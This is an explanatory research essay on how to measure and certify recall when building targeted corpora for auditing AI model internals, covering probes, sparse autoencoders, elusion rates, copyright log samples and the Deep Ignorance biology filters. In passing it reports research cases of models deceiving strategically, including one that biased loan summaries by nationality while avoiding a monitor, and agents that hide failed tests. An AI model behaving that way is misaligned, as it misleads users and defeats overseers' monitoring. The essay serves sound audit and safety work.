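# Recall guarantees for targeted corpora used to audit the internals of AI models

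## What a targeted corpus is for and how completeness is measured

A targeted corpus is a set of documents about one risk area, such as deception or biological weapons, that auditors gather to study how an AI model represents that area. Auditors need one when they want to examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers. They usually build it by searching a larger body of text, such as the model's training data or logs of its conversations with users. Such a search rarely finds everything. Missing a few near-copies of documents already found does little harm to the audit, but if the search misses a whole kind of case, such as every document about lying by omission, the auditor may never see what the model learned from those documents and won't be able to tell from the results that anything is missing. Auditors therefore need to know what share of the relevant documents the search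 found, and be able to demonstrate it to people who took no part in the search.

### How auditors look inside a model

A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers for every token, called an activation. Activations contain the information the model has extracted from the text so far, but nobody can read that information directly from the numbers, because each activation represents far more concepts than it has numbers.

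One way to get at them is a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations to detect one property, such as deception. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe how they built probes at Google DeepMind to spot requests for help with cyberattacks. They start with texts that carry a label, harmful or harmless. They run each text through the model, store the activations from one layer near the middle, and fit a classifier that predicts the label from them. In the simplest design, the linear probe, the classifier is a single list of weights *w*. For a text of *n* tokens with activations *x₁* to *xₙ*, the score is

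score = (1/*n*) × (*w*·*x₁* + … + *w*·*xₙ*)

and a score above a chosen threshold counts as a hit. Probes are cheap, since the model computes the activations anyway.

A probe learns what a property is only from its labelled texts, so it can easily learn something else that those texts have in common. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, compared linear lie and deception probes from earlier work that differed mainly in their training text. One test gave the model sums such as 7 + 6 and told it to answer in square brackets. The test then paired a correct answer in the wrong brackets with a wrong answer in the right ones. On a scale where 1 means perfect separation of true from false and 0.5 means chance, every earlier probe but one scored below 0.4 on Llama 3.3 70B, and the exception ranked true and false the wrong way round on other tests. Most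 of the probes, it seems, had learned to detect obedience to instructions, which went along with truth in their training text. Von Klinski and colleagues then trained their own linear probe on simple facts and on questions where an instruction demanded the wrong answer. It scored 1.0, which is unsurprising because they chose the extra text to break this link, but it also did best at catching falsehoods that models produced while playing a character.

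A corpus also needs to cover different types of deception, because an auditor whose corpus holds only one type will probably end up with a probe for that type. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports on 2,000 deception probes. Choosing the best all-purpose probe raised performance by 0.032 on the same scale, while matching probes to particular types of deception in hindsight raised it by 0.108. Other risk areas also need suitable text. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) lists suitable training data among the things still needed before its probes can be extended to biological weapons.

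A sparse autoencoder works without labels. It is a network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, write this as

*x* ≈ *x₀* + *f₁*(*x*)*d₁* + *f₂*(*x*)*d₂* + … + *f_M*(*x*)*d_M*

Here *x* is the activation and *x₀* a constant. Each *d* is a feature, a direction in the activations that the autoencoder has learned, and each *f* is how strongly that feature is active. *M* is much larger than the number of values in *x*, but training penalises using many features at once, so nearly all the strengths are zero for any given token. Ideally each feature matches one concept, but *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that a poor feature may respond to several unrelated concepts or show no clear pattern.

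This method uses text at several points. The training text shapes which features the autoencoder learns. The usual way to find out what each feature stands for, described in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), is to have a model write a description from the passages that activate the feature most. To audit models with planted medical biases, *How to train your model organism* (2026) used feature labels that a pipeline had rewritten based on clinical texts. Auditors also need text to decide which features to examine, because an autoencoder may have tens of thousands. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), for example, kept the 50 features that responded most strongly to each of its groups of prompts. A feature that responds only to a kind of document missing from the corpus would not make such a list.

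### Why a general sample of text is not enough

A large random sample of ordinary text contains few documents on rare subjects, though it has the advantage of not depending on the auditor's guesses about what matters. If one document in every *N* is relevant, it takes *N* random draws on average to find one (Grossman and Cormack, 2018, *Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery*). At one in 10,000, a random sample of 100,000 documents holds about ten relevant ones. That is little data for a probe, and it is unlikely to include every kind of case.

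Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. Researchers usually train them on broad text, so their fixed number of features mostly represent common patterns. *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) cites an earlier estimate that an autoencoder may need a billion features to reliably capture a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. O'Neill and colleagues cite a case in which Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but an autoencoder with 34 million features had features for only about 60 percent of them. The absence of a feature is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the concept. One response is to train specialised autoencoders on text from a single field, but this also requires finding that text first.

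*Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) warns that many highly active features reflect punctuation, formatting or general habits of discourse, so an auditor needs ordinary text for comparison as well as text on the subject. Ordinary text is easier to find than the rare documents on the subject.

### Four measures from one table

Call the fixed, listed body of documents that the auditor searches the collection. The search splits it into a candidate set, which it selects, and an excluded set, which is all the rest. Each document is also either relevant to the risk area or not, which gives four groups:

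| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate set | *A* (found) | *B* (false alarms) | *A* + *B* |
| Excluded set | *C* (missed) | *D* (rightly left out) | *C* + *D* |
| Collection | *A* + *C* | *B* + *D* | *A* + *B* + *C* + *D* |

The measures are ratios of these counts:

- Recall is the share of all relevant documents that the search found, *A* / (*A* + *C*).
- Precision is the share of the candidate set that is relevant, *A* / (*A* + *B*).
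- Prevalence is the share of the whole collection that is relevant, (*A* + *C*) / (*A* + *B* + *C* + *D*). Lawyers often call it richness.
- The elusion rate is the share of the excluded set that is relevant, *C* / (*C* + *D*).

Recall measures completeness, but it is hard to know because it depends on *C*, the number of relevant documents in the excluded set. An auditor with enough time can count *A* and *B* by reading the whole candidate set, but the search exists so that nobody has to read the excluded set. EDRM/Duke Law's *Technology Assisted Review (TAR) Guidelines* (2019) describe one standard way to estimate *C*. Reviewers label a random sample of the excluded set and multiply the share that is relevant, called the elusion rate, by the size of the set. Adding that estimate to the number of relevant documents found gives the denominator of recall.

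Accuracy, another figure people often quote, is the share of all documents that the search classified correctly, (*A* + *D*) / (*A* + *B* + *C* + *D*). It is close to useless for rare subjects. The University of Pennsylvania's *The accuracy of yes/no classification*, a set of course notes, points students to a method for telling whether a lottery ticket will win that is right 99.999992849 percent of the time. Calling every ticket a loser achieves that accuracy when the odds of winning are about one in 14 million.

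### The same elusion rate, two very different searches

Suppose a search of 10,000,000 documents selects 100,000 and excludes 9,900,000. The selected set contains 30,000 relevant documents in the common-risk version and only 300 in the rare-risk version. In both versions, the elusion rate is 0.01 percent, meaning that one in 10,000 excluded documents is relevant. Although this rate is low, the excluded set still contains 9,900,000 × 0.0001 = 990 relevant documents.

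| | Common risk | Rare risk |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents found | 30,000 | 300 |
| Relevant documents missed | 990 | 990 |
| All relevant documents | 30,990 | 1,290 |
| Prevalence | 0.31% | 0.013% |
| Precision | 30% | 0.3% |
| Elusion rate | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Accuracy | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| Recall | 97% | 23% |

The common-risk search found 30,000 of 30,990 relevant documents, about 97 percent, while the rare-risk search found only 300 of 1,290, about 23 percent. Yet the two searches have identical elusion and nearly identical accuracy. In the rare-risk version, a search that selected nothing would have zero recall but 99.99 percent accuracy, which is higher than the real search's accuracy.

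An elusion rate means something only next to the prevalence. The table gives the exact relation:

recall = 1 − (excluded share of the collection) × (elusion rate / prevalence)

With 99 percent of the collection excluded, recall is high only when the elusion rate is a small fraction of the prevalence. The elusion rate is about a thirtieth of the prevalence in the common-risk version, but more than three quarters of it in the rare-risk version, so the excluded set there is nearly as rich in relevant documents as the whole collection. To reach 97 percent recall in the rare-risk version, the search could miss only about ten documents, an elusion rate of roughly one in a million.

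Small samples can also miss the problem. If the auditor drew 5,000 documents at random from the excluded set in the rare-risk version, the sample would contain no relevant documents about six times in ten. In those cases, the auditor would report an observed elusion rate of zero for a search with 23 percent recall. A defensible claim needs a confidence bound to account for this chance.

Professionals make this mistake. Grossman and Cormack quote a software vendor's customer story in which reviewers overturned only 2 percent of the "non-responsive" labels and so "felt confident" that they had found every potentially relevant document. In the common-risk version, if 2 percent of the excluded set were relevant, the search would have missed 198,000 relevant documents and its recall would be 13 percent.

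Recall also counts every document equally. The percentage would be the same whether the 990 missed documents were scattered at random or were all the documents of one kind. The difference matters a great deal to an auditor who wants to know what a model has learned, and even 97 percent recall does not show which of the two has happened.

### Two fields that have to convince outsiders

Legal discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which the parties request and exchange relevant documents. *Gamesmanship in Modern Discovery Tech* calls it arguably the central process in modern complex litigation. The side that holds the documents usually searches them, so the opponent sees only what the search produced and must trust that the search was adequate. In large cases lawyers rely on technology-assisted review, in which a trained model ranks or selects the documents people read, and the parties then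 argue about the model. *Vulnerabilities in Discovery Tech* (2021) describes a suit against a city in which the court, after two years of complaints about delay, directed the city to use such software on millions of documents. The plaintiffs objected that the city had trained it badly and that it failed to find the documents they had requested. The court disagreed but still examined the process in private. The EDRM/Duke Law guidelines state that "the standard in discovery is reasonableness, not perfection", which leaves the parties to argue about how much a reasonable search may miss.

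In a systematic review, researchers try to collect all the studies on a question, usually a medical one, and assess them together by a published method. Doctors and patients who took no part in it then act on the result. An incomplete search can bias the review, because studies with disappointing results are less likely to reach a journal, and a search limited to journals will make a treatment look better than it is. Cochrane, an organisation that produces health care reviews and sets standards for them, therefore wants searches to be "as extensive as possible" and encourages reviewers to ask around for unpublished studies. It also tells them to "maximize sensitivity whilst striving for reasonable precision" (sensitivity is another name for recall). *A practical guide to evaluating sensitivity of literature search strings* explains that there is a trade-off between the two, since a search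 with many broad terms returns many irrelevant records, while one with a few precise terms misses studies whose summaries use vaguer language.

Lawyers generally work from a set of files they can count, so they can draw a random sample from whatever the search left out. Medical reviewers cannot sample from everything their search missed, because they have no complete list of published and unpublished studies. An auditor with access to a model's training corpus can sample the excluded documents as lawyers do, but one who gathers documents from the open web faces the same limit as medical reviewers.

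## Fixing the collection and the definition of a relevant document

To calculate recall, we need to know how many documents in the collection are relevant. Counting or estimating them requires a list of the collection and a written rule for what makes a document relevant. *SemReuse* (Tran-Truong, Kieu and colleagues, 2027) defines both formally for a system that filters documents with a language model. It starts from a fixed list of items and a judge, usually a language model, that marks each item 1 if it meets a written condition and 0 if it does not. Recall is then the share of the items marked 1 that the search returns.

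The judge has to give the same answer about the same item every time. The auditor can arrange this, for example, by fixing the model, prompt and settings, or by storing each answer. The judge's answer is the reference label, the judgement of relevance that the audit treats as correct. Tran-Truong and colleagues do not assume that this label matches a person's judgement, so recall of 95 percent against one model's labels may be higher or lower against an expert's. They also define recall as 1 when no item in the list meets the condition, so an auditor who searches for a kind of deception that the collection doesn't contain will get a perfect score. This is a good reason to print the number of relevant documents next to the percentage.

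### Three kinds of collection

A training corpus is the easiest kind to fix because the auditor can name a dated version of it, but outsiders rarely have the files. In the copyright suits against OpenAI, the News Plaintiffs (2026), a group that includes the New York Times, describe asking for a list of every item in the training data. At first they got access to laptops in a single room in San Francisco instead. An auditor in that position can report recall only for the datasets on the laptops.

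Stored logs of conversations or of an agent's actions change while the auditor works, as users add new ones and companies delete old ones, so the list needs a cut-off date and a copy that nobody can alter. Tran-Truong and colleagues record which items existed when they ran each search, so that their system never treats an item added later as one that the search rejected. Logs also have no natural unit. If one of the ten exchanges in a conversation is deceptive, the auditor could count one relevant document out of one by treating the conversation as the document, or one out of ten by treating each exchange as a document. For an agent that works for hours, the choice between whole runs and single steps can greatly change the prevalence.

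Text generated for the audit has no fixed total, because the auditor can always generate more. Suppose an auditor has a model produce 10,000 role-played conversations and uses a classifier to pick out the deceptive ones. Recall is then the share of the deceptive conversations in that batch that the classifier picked out. It doesn't cover every deceptive conversation the model could produce, and different prompts might bring out kinds that the batch lacks. The auditor should also keep outputs that looked useless, since discarding them before counting shrinks the denominator.

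### Three rules for deception

An auditor could count a document as deceptive if it contains a false statement, if it contains a statement that the model itself represents as false, or if the model is misleading someone strategically. Suppose a search of agent logs returns 500 transcripts, and the auditor scores it under each rule:

| Relevance rule | Relevant in the collection | Found | Recall |
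|---|---|---|---|
| Any false statement | 10,000 | 400 | 4% |
| A statement the model represents as false | 800 | 320 | 40% |
| Strategic misleading | 100 | 90 | 90% |

The numbers are invented, but gaps of this size are plausible because models make many honest mistakes. A developer could get a good figure by choosing the rule after seeing the results, so the auditor should write down the rule before the search.

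An auditor can check for false statements using only the facts, but the other two rules require knowing something about the model. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that this is much harder than earlier work assumed. They define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. A model that gets a recent event wrong because its training data stopped too early has said something false without knowing it. A model trained to give wrong answers to any user called Alice may know the right answer, but it probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything.

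A model can mislead strategically without making a false statement. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that learned, through training rewards, to summarise loan applications from certain nationalities in more critical language. It never mentioned nationality, which let it get past a monitor. They say it is unclear whether the model planned this or had only learned a reflex. To find out, a researcher would have to change the prompt in small ways and see how the behaviour changes. For a stored log, that means running the model again, so the log may be impossible to label if the developer has retired the model.

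Role-play is harder to classify. In one scenario from the MASK test, the model plays a Secret Service agent who guards classified documents under the White House and is hiding a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but added stage directions about its posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. Smith and colleagues doubt that it believed in the situation or meant to fool anyone. Another prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini then held to that identity so firmly that the researchers think its belief had really changed, which would make its claim to be Qwen false but sincere.

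One way around these problems is to label a transcript as deceptive when the model states an intention to deceive in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. This works fairly well for current models, according to Smith and colleagues, but it counts every case of unstated deception as honest. An auditor who uses it measures recall only for stated deception and should name the category accordingly.

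A written rule therefore needs instructions for labelling honest mistakes, role-play, trained reflexes and changed beliefs, and probably a separate label for cases nobody can settle. The auditor can then compute recall twice, counting the unsettled cases first as relevant and then as irrelevant. If the two figures are far apart, the definition is a bigger problem than the search. Labellers can still disagree about particular documents even when the rule is clear.

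### Proxy knowledge and taxonomy for biological weapons

A precise rule for which documents about biological weapons are dangerous could do harm by telling readers what to look for. Few people are qualified to judge such documents, and confirmed examples would be too dangerous to share with outsiders who wanted to check the labels. Researchers therefore label proxy knowledge, which is legitimate expert material that is close to the hazardous kind and that someone with the hazardous knowledge would probably also have. WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a public set of test questions, takes this approach, as do the Deep Ignorance filters for training text.

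Recall measured on proxy documents supports only an indirect claim about hazardous ones. A search may find 95 percent of the proxy documents and still miss a hazardous document that looks nothing like them. The auditor should say that the recall figure is for proxy knowledge and explain why the proxy is a reasonable stand-in.

Relevance is easier to define for protein and genome data, because databases already record which organism a sequence comes from. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues removed viral proteins from a dated release of UniRef50, a public database that groups similar protein sequences into clusters. They used a standard taxonomy to define nested sets, from all viruses down to viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus), viruses that infect humans, viral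 pathogens of concern, and influenza A alone. Anyone with the same release and taxonomy can rebuild the set of viral proteins and get the same denominator for recall. Evo 2's developers used a similar rule to exclude viruses that infect eukaryotes from the genomes they trained the model on.

Taxonomy still requires some judgement, since someone has to decide which pathogens are of concern. It also records where a sequence came from, not what a model can learn from it. Maiwald and colleagues added an even broader set that includes non-viral proteins closely related to viral ones. When they removed only the viral proteins, larger models were still better than smaller ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. The improvement from the smallest model to the largest was 36 percent as large as it was for unfiltered models. The filtered models had evidently learned something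 about viruses from sequences that the taxonomic rule counts as irrelevant.

Among viral families with at least 20 test sequences, the retrovirus family accounted for about 77.5 percent of the largest filtered model's loss in predicting viral sequences. An auditor working with such data should therefore report recall for each family.

### Losses before the search begins

Documents can drop out before the search whose recall the auditor reports. A company may never hand over some sources, or may keep only a sample. Lawyers often use keywords to narrow a large set of files before a trained model ranks the rest. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* gives an example in which the keywords have 50 percent recall and the review that follows has 70 percent, so overall recall is 0.5 × 0.7, or 35 percent.

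With 1,000 relevant documents, the keywords keep 500 and the review finds 350 of those. The general formula is

overall recall = (kept by keywords / all relevant) × (found by review / kept by keywords)

The product is exact only if the 70 percent was measured on relevant documents that the keywords kept, because otherwise the number kept doesn't cancel out. Suppose the auditor instead tested the reviewing model on a random sample of the whole collection, and it recognised 70 percent of the relevant documents there. The model might recognise 90 percent of the relevant documents that contain the keywords, which tend to be the obvious ones, but only 50 percent of the others. Since the keywords keep half of the relevant documents, overall recall would then be 45 percent. If the model did better on the others, recall could be as low as 20 percent. The auditor can't tell these cases apart from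 the two recall figures alone.

The same care applies to a recall certificate, a lower bound on recall that holds with a stated probability over the random draw of the audit sample (documents drawn and labelled only to test the search). A certificate for the review alone ignores everything that the keywords removed. To cover both steps, the auditor has to carry the missed documents forward as counts. Say the search found 350 confirmed relevant documents, and random samples put upper limits on the losses: at most 600 relevant documents removed by the keywords and at most 190 missed in review, each with 97.5 percent confidence. Then

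overall recall ≥ 350 / (350 + 600 + 190) ≈ 31%

with at least 95 percent confidence, because the two chances of error add up to at most 5 percent. Leaving out the 600 would give 65 percent. Multiplying two separate lower bounds is also valid, but if each holds with 95 percent confidence, the product is only sure to hold with 90 percent. An auditor who still has access to everything the keywords removed can avoid the bookkeeping by sampling from all the documents that the search failed to return, whichever step dropped them.

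Sampling a collection cannot put a limit on how many relevant documents were left out of it. If a company leaves out its business customers' logs, the auditor has to state the omission and restrict the recall claim to the documents that were included.

Random sampling does less harm to a collection than a keyword cut because it gives every kind of document the same chance of being kept. It can still leave very few examples of a rare kind, as with two groups of copyright cases.

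### Samples of chatbot logs in two copyright disputes

In *Concord v. Anthropic*, music publishers wanted records of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, handling song lyrics. In March 2025, Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen (2025) ordered a "statistically significant sample" and barred Anthropic from arguing that the sample failed to represent the full six-month dataset. That dataset held hundreds of millions of records, according to a declaration filed in support of Anthropic. Both sides accepted 95 percent confidence and a prevalence of 0.006 percent, but disagreed about the margin of error. In the *Joint Discovery Submission re sampling protocol* (2025), the publishers argued for a margin of 5 percent of the estimate, which required 24.5 million records. Anthropic proposed sampling 1 million records, which gave a margin of 25 percent.

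The court chose about 11.3 percent. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (2025), the judge told Anthropic to produce 5 million pairs of prompts and outputs. Half had to come at random from September 22 to October 18, 2023, just before the publishers sued, and half at random from October 19, 2023, to March 22, 2024. For something this rare, the margin depends almost entirely on how many relevant records the sample is likely to contain:

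relative margin ≈ 1.96 / √(sample size × prevalence) = 1.96 / √300 ≈ 11.3%

So the court ordered 5 million records to obtain about 300 relevant ones. An analyst can use the sample to estimate how often Claude handled lyrics in those six months and, less precisely, to compare the periods before and after the suit. Pooling the two halves of the sample would bias the estimate, because the first period lasted 27 days and the second 156. The analyst has to weight each period's rate by the number of records it originally held. If traffic was steady and lyrics were equally common throughout, the weighting widens the margin of error to about 14 percent.

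The sample would be a poor targeted corpus. Its 5 million records are at most 2.5 percent of the total, which is at least 200 million, so it would contain about that share of the relevant records. A kind of request that made up 1 percent of the relevant records would appear in the sample about three times.

In their suits against OpenAI, the news publishers first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion ChatGPT conversations, later asked for 120 million and eventually accepted 20 million. OpenAI (2025) told the court that the publishers picked nearly 20 million conversations from a list of metadata (details such as the date), and that OpenAI then retrieved them and removed identifying information. The publishers describe the sample as "carefully selected to represent, as much as possible," all of ChatGPT's output. But a confidence interval requires a random sample, which is not the same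 as a carefully selected one.

OpenAI wanted to search the 20 million conversations for those related to the publishers' works and hand over only those. It cited the publishers' own estimate that between 0.001 and 0.006 percent of conversations were relevant, or 200 to 1,200 in the sample, and argued that handing over the rest would needlessly expose users' private lives. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, in an *Order* of November 2025, required all 20 million, citing the *Concord* case. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Judge Sidney Stein upheld the decision in January 2026. The decision matters for measuring recall because, with only the search results, the publishers could not have sampled what the search had missed.

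The sample still has gaps. According to the law firm Anderson Kill, it covers December 2022 to November 2024 and leaves out temporary chats, deleted chats and business customers' logs. OpenAI's first version contained more than 19 billion redactions, and the judge called it "unusable". OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions in January 2026. In July the News Plaintiffs asked for sanctions, alleging that OpenAI had replaced over a million of the chosen conversations because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. They say this left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had looked up their articles online. OpenAI accused them of trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026).

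If the publishers' figures are right, OpenAI replaced about 9 percent of the sample. That could matter here because relevant conversations are expected to be rare, though it would hardly affect an estimate of something common. If one in 1,000 of the replaced conversations had been relevant, more than 1,700 relevant conversations would have been lost, compared with the 200 to 1,200 expected in the whole sample. Nobody has shown that this happened, but the surviving logs alone aren't enough to rule it out.

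In March 2026 Judge Wang also ordered OpenAI to produce two more sets of logs that it already held, one of 78 million and one of 10 million, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that follows the litigation. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) explains that these logs predate a filter OpenAI introduced to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles. They may well contain more examples of copied text than the 20 million logs do, but they can't show how often ChatGPT copies text with the filter running.

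## Building the candidate set

After settling on the collection and the relevance rule, the auditor usually starts the search with a few seed documents, which are already known to be relevant, such as a dozen agent logs that experts agree are deceptive. The auditor then looks for similar documents in the collection, which may hold hundreds of millions. Search methods define similarity differently, so they miss different documents.

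### Ranking documents by their likeness to the seeds

BM25, a standard formula for keyword search, compares words. For each query word that a document contains, it adds

*r* × *f*(*k* + 1) / (*f* + *k*(1 − *b* + *bl*))

to the document's score. Here *r* is larger for words that few documents contain, *f* is how often the word occurs in the document, *l* is the document's length divided by the average length, and *k* and *b* are constants. If *k* is 1.2, ten uses of a word in a document of average length count only about twice as much as one use, so repetition soon stops helping. To search with seeds, the auditor uses their full text as the query.

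BM25 takes little compute and is good at finding exact names, such as that of a virus strain. But it gives a score of zero to any document that shares no words with the query, regardless of meaning. If the seeds use words like "lying" and "misleading", BM25 may give a very low rank to a log in which an agent leaves a failed test out of its report. Using whole documents as the query also adds their genre's vocabulary, so if the seeds come from scientific papers, BM25 will favour other scientific papers.

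Embedding search compares meanings instead. A neural network turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and training has taught it to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The auditor ranks documents by the cosine similarity between their embedding *a* and a seed's embedding *s*:

similarity = (*a*·*s*) / (length of *a* × length of *s*)

Embedding search can find a paraphrase that shares no words with the seed. It is weaker on long documents, because a single deceptive step in a log of several hundred steps hardly changes the embedding of the whole. Splitting documents into passages helps. Searching with each seed separately also helps, because the average of the embeddings of a seed about fraud and a seed about flattery may not lie close to either subject.

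TracIn, a gradient-based method, ranks documents by how useful they would be as training data. A gradient lists how a model's loss (its error on a piece of text) would change if each of its weights changed slightly. For a candidate document *z* and a seed *s*, the score is

TracIn(*z*, *s*) = ∇*L*(*z*) · ∇*L*(*s*)

A positive score means that a small training step on *z* would also reduce the loss on *s*. The score is a sensible way to choose training text, but it doesn't measure relevance. A relevant document that the model already handles well will have a small gradient and will probably rank low. Calculating a gradient for every document also takes a lot of compute, so in practice another method has to cut the collection down first.

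### The retrieval behind specialised sparse autoencoders

Muhamed and colleagues compared these three methods in November 2024, in the paper that introduced specialised sparse autoencoders. To find features for rare concepts without training an enormous autoencoder, they started with a small seed set, retrieved similar text from the language model's training data, and continued training a general autoencoder on the retrieved text.

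The physics test used an autoencoder with 16,384 features, trained on activations from the middle of Gemma-2b, a small Google model. The seeds were 9,200 tokens of physics papers from arXiv, about as much text as one paper contains. BM25 and Contriever, an embedding model, each retrieved 13.9 million tokens from OpenWebText, an open collection of web pages. That is roughly 1,500 times as much text as the seeds. The TracIn selection was the 13.9 million tokens with the best TracIn scores, after one of those two methods had cut OpenWebText to 1 percent of its size.

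They judged each selection by the autoencoder trained on it. They replaced Gemma's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions and measured how well Gemma could still predict the next token. They ran this test on 4.8 million tokens of arXiv physics and on 700,000 tokens of physics questions and instructions. The second set was used to check whether the autoencoder had learned physics or only the style of physics papers.

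Embedding search beat BM25 on both tests. BM25 did reasonably well on the papers but much worse on the instructions, perhaps because it had matched the wording of the seeds. Training repeatedly on the seeds themselves similarly improved results on papers but harmed them on instructions. After reranking with TracIn, the BM25 selection did as well as the reranked embedding selection, but reranking gave only a marginal gain over embedding search alone. Training on any of the targeted selections beat further training on all of OpenWebText.

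A second experiment began with 4,072 tokens of toxic text and retrieved 5.25 million. Embedding search again beat BM25, and TracIn again added a little. In a third experiment, Muhamed and colleagues began with only five professional biographies and retrieved 8 million tokens. Autoencoders trained on those tokens helped remove gender bias from a classifier.

The paper describes its retrieval as "high-recall", but its data-selection results contain no estimate of recall. It fixes the amount of text to retrieve without estimating how much relevant text OpenWebText contains. If OpenWebText held 139 million tokens of physics, a selection of 13.9 million could have had at most 10 percent recall. TracIn could not recover text that the first selection step had removed. The prediction scores don't establish recall either. They are averages, so a search that missed every document about a small branch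 of physics might have produced almost the same score.

Muhamed and colleagues warn that unrepresentative seeds could produce an autoencoder that fails to capture relevant concepts. An auditor can reduce this risk by listing the known kinds of cases and finding seeds for each, but this won't cover kinds nobody has thought of.

Later work on autoencoders for particular fields has mostly avoided retrieval. O'Neill and colleagues pooled about 195,000 medical examples from existing question sets. About 94 percent came from a single set of medical entrance exam questions, so the corpus offers little evidence of how doctors write notes or patients describe symptoms. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, left the general autoencoder unchanged and trained a small second one to predict what the first failed to reconstruct. They used ready-made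 datasets of chemistry, Russian text and United Nations debates, with a billion training tokens for each. Both approaches improved reconstruction in the chosen field. They are less useful for studying deception in a company's logs, because no ready-made dataset exists.

Other researchers have turned the process around and used autoencoder features to choose data. Zhang, Hulkund and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Tail*, did this for images. For each feature *c*, they add up its activations *x* over the chosen images, and they pick images to maximise

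sum over features of log(1 + total activation of feature *c*)

The logarithm makes each further example of a common concept worth less, so the selection favours rare concepts. On a dataset of bird photographs, a classifier trained on the 10 percent selected this way reached 42.9 percent accuracy, compared with 35.6 percent for a random selection. The experiments also showed that favouring rare concepts too strongly can hurt performance, so the method gives extra credit to images whose neighbours share the concept. *H-MSAE* (2026) applies a similar idea to text used to train models to follow instructions, with features arranged from broad to specific.

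An auditor could use this approach to choose a varied set of documents to read from a large candidate set. Using it to decide what to search for is riskier. If the autoencoder has no feature for a kind of deception, finding examples of it does not raise the formula's score, and filling such gaps was the reason for building a targeted corpus.

### Classifiers, active learning and language models

With enough labelled documents, the auditor can train a classifier to estimate how likely each document is to be relevant, then select the documents whose estimate, or proxy score, is above a threshold. A classifier can learn combinations of clues that no single query expresses. But like a probe, it may learn something else that the relevant examples share, such as the style of scientific papers. Lowering the threshold can raise recall, but it also gives the auditor more to read. The auditor needs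 labelled documents that were not used in training to choose a threshold with a recall guarantee.

Continuous active learning, which Cormack and Grossman developed for legal discovery, keeps training the classifier during the review. The steps are:

1. Train a classifier on the seeds and some documents presumed irrelevant.
2. Rank the collection and have reviewers label the documents at the top.
3. Add the new labels to the training set and train again.
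4. Repeat until the top of the ranking yields few new relevant documents.

Each discovery can lead to others that look less like the seeds. A search that starts with investment fraud might find a case involving forged accounts, then forged test results, then coding agents that fake their tests. But reviewers see only what the current classifier ranks highly. If nothing in the collection connects fraud to flattery, the classifier may rank flattery near the bottom throughout. The yield then falls just as it would if the search had found everything, so deciding when to stop is a separate problem.

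A large language model can instead read each document and apply the written relevance rule. It needs few or no training examples and can follow instructions such as "exclude role-play". It still tends to miss documents whose relevance depends on something outside the text. For example, an agent's false report that it ran a test looks the same as a true one if the test logs are stored elsewhere.

Computation is another obstacle to screening with language models. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3.3 70B to label about 75,000 web documents for *Deep Ignorance*, which took roughly 4.45 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. At that rate, screening all 410 million documents in their main training set would have taken nearly eight times as much computation as training the language model they were building. Auditors therefore tend to give language models only the documents already selected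 by a method that needs less computation, which carries the same risk of losing relevant documents early as a keyword cut.

### The Deep Ignorance filters

O'Brien and colleagues wanted to keep a 6.9-billion-parameter model from learning proxy knowledge about biological weapons, so they tried to find and remove every document that contained it before training. An auditor faces the same search problem but studies the candidate set instead of discarding it.

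The pipeline starts with a blocklist. The researchers used Llama 3.3 70B to extract technical terms that are rare in ordinary text from 15,231 proxy-knowledge papers that accompany the WMDP test. They then had the model check the terms again and dropped those that were also common in general biology papers, which left 6,178. The pipeline flags any document with at least two of these terms as suspicious. It flagged 8.42 percent of the main training set, about 34.5 million documents.

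The strong version of the filter removes everything the blocklist flags. The weak version sends flagged documents from the final stage of training to a classifier based on ModernBERT, a small language model, and removes only those that score above a very low threshold, 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. It removed about 5 percent of the final-stage documents. The researchers trained the classifier on 198,184 documents. Because the expert-labelled examples were nearly all scientific papers, the researchers had another model rewrite papers as articles, lectures and exams, and added the web documents that Llama had labelled.

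They tested the blocklist on documents held back from training:

| | Papers and rewrites | The same plus web documents labelled by Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents | about 9,780 | about 10,810 |
| Precision | 58.28% | 44.02% |
| Recall | 98.02% | 98.21% |
| Relevant documents missed | about 194 | about 194 |

The last row follows from the others. Adding about 1,000 relevant web documents added no misses because the only web documents Llama labelled were ones the blocklist had already flagged. The second recall figure therefore does not measure how many relevant web pages the blocklist overlooks.

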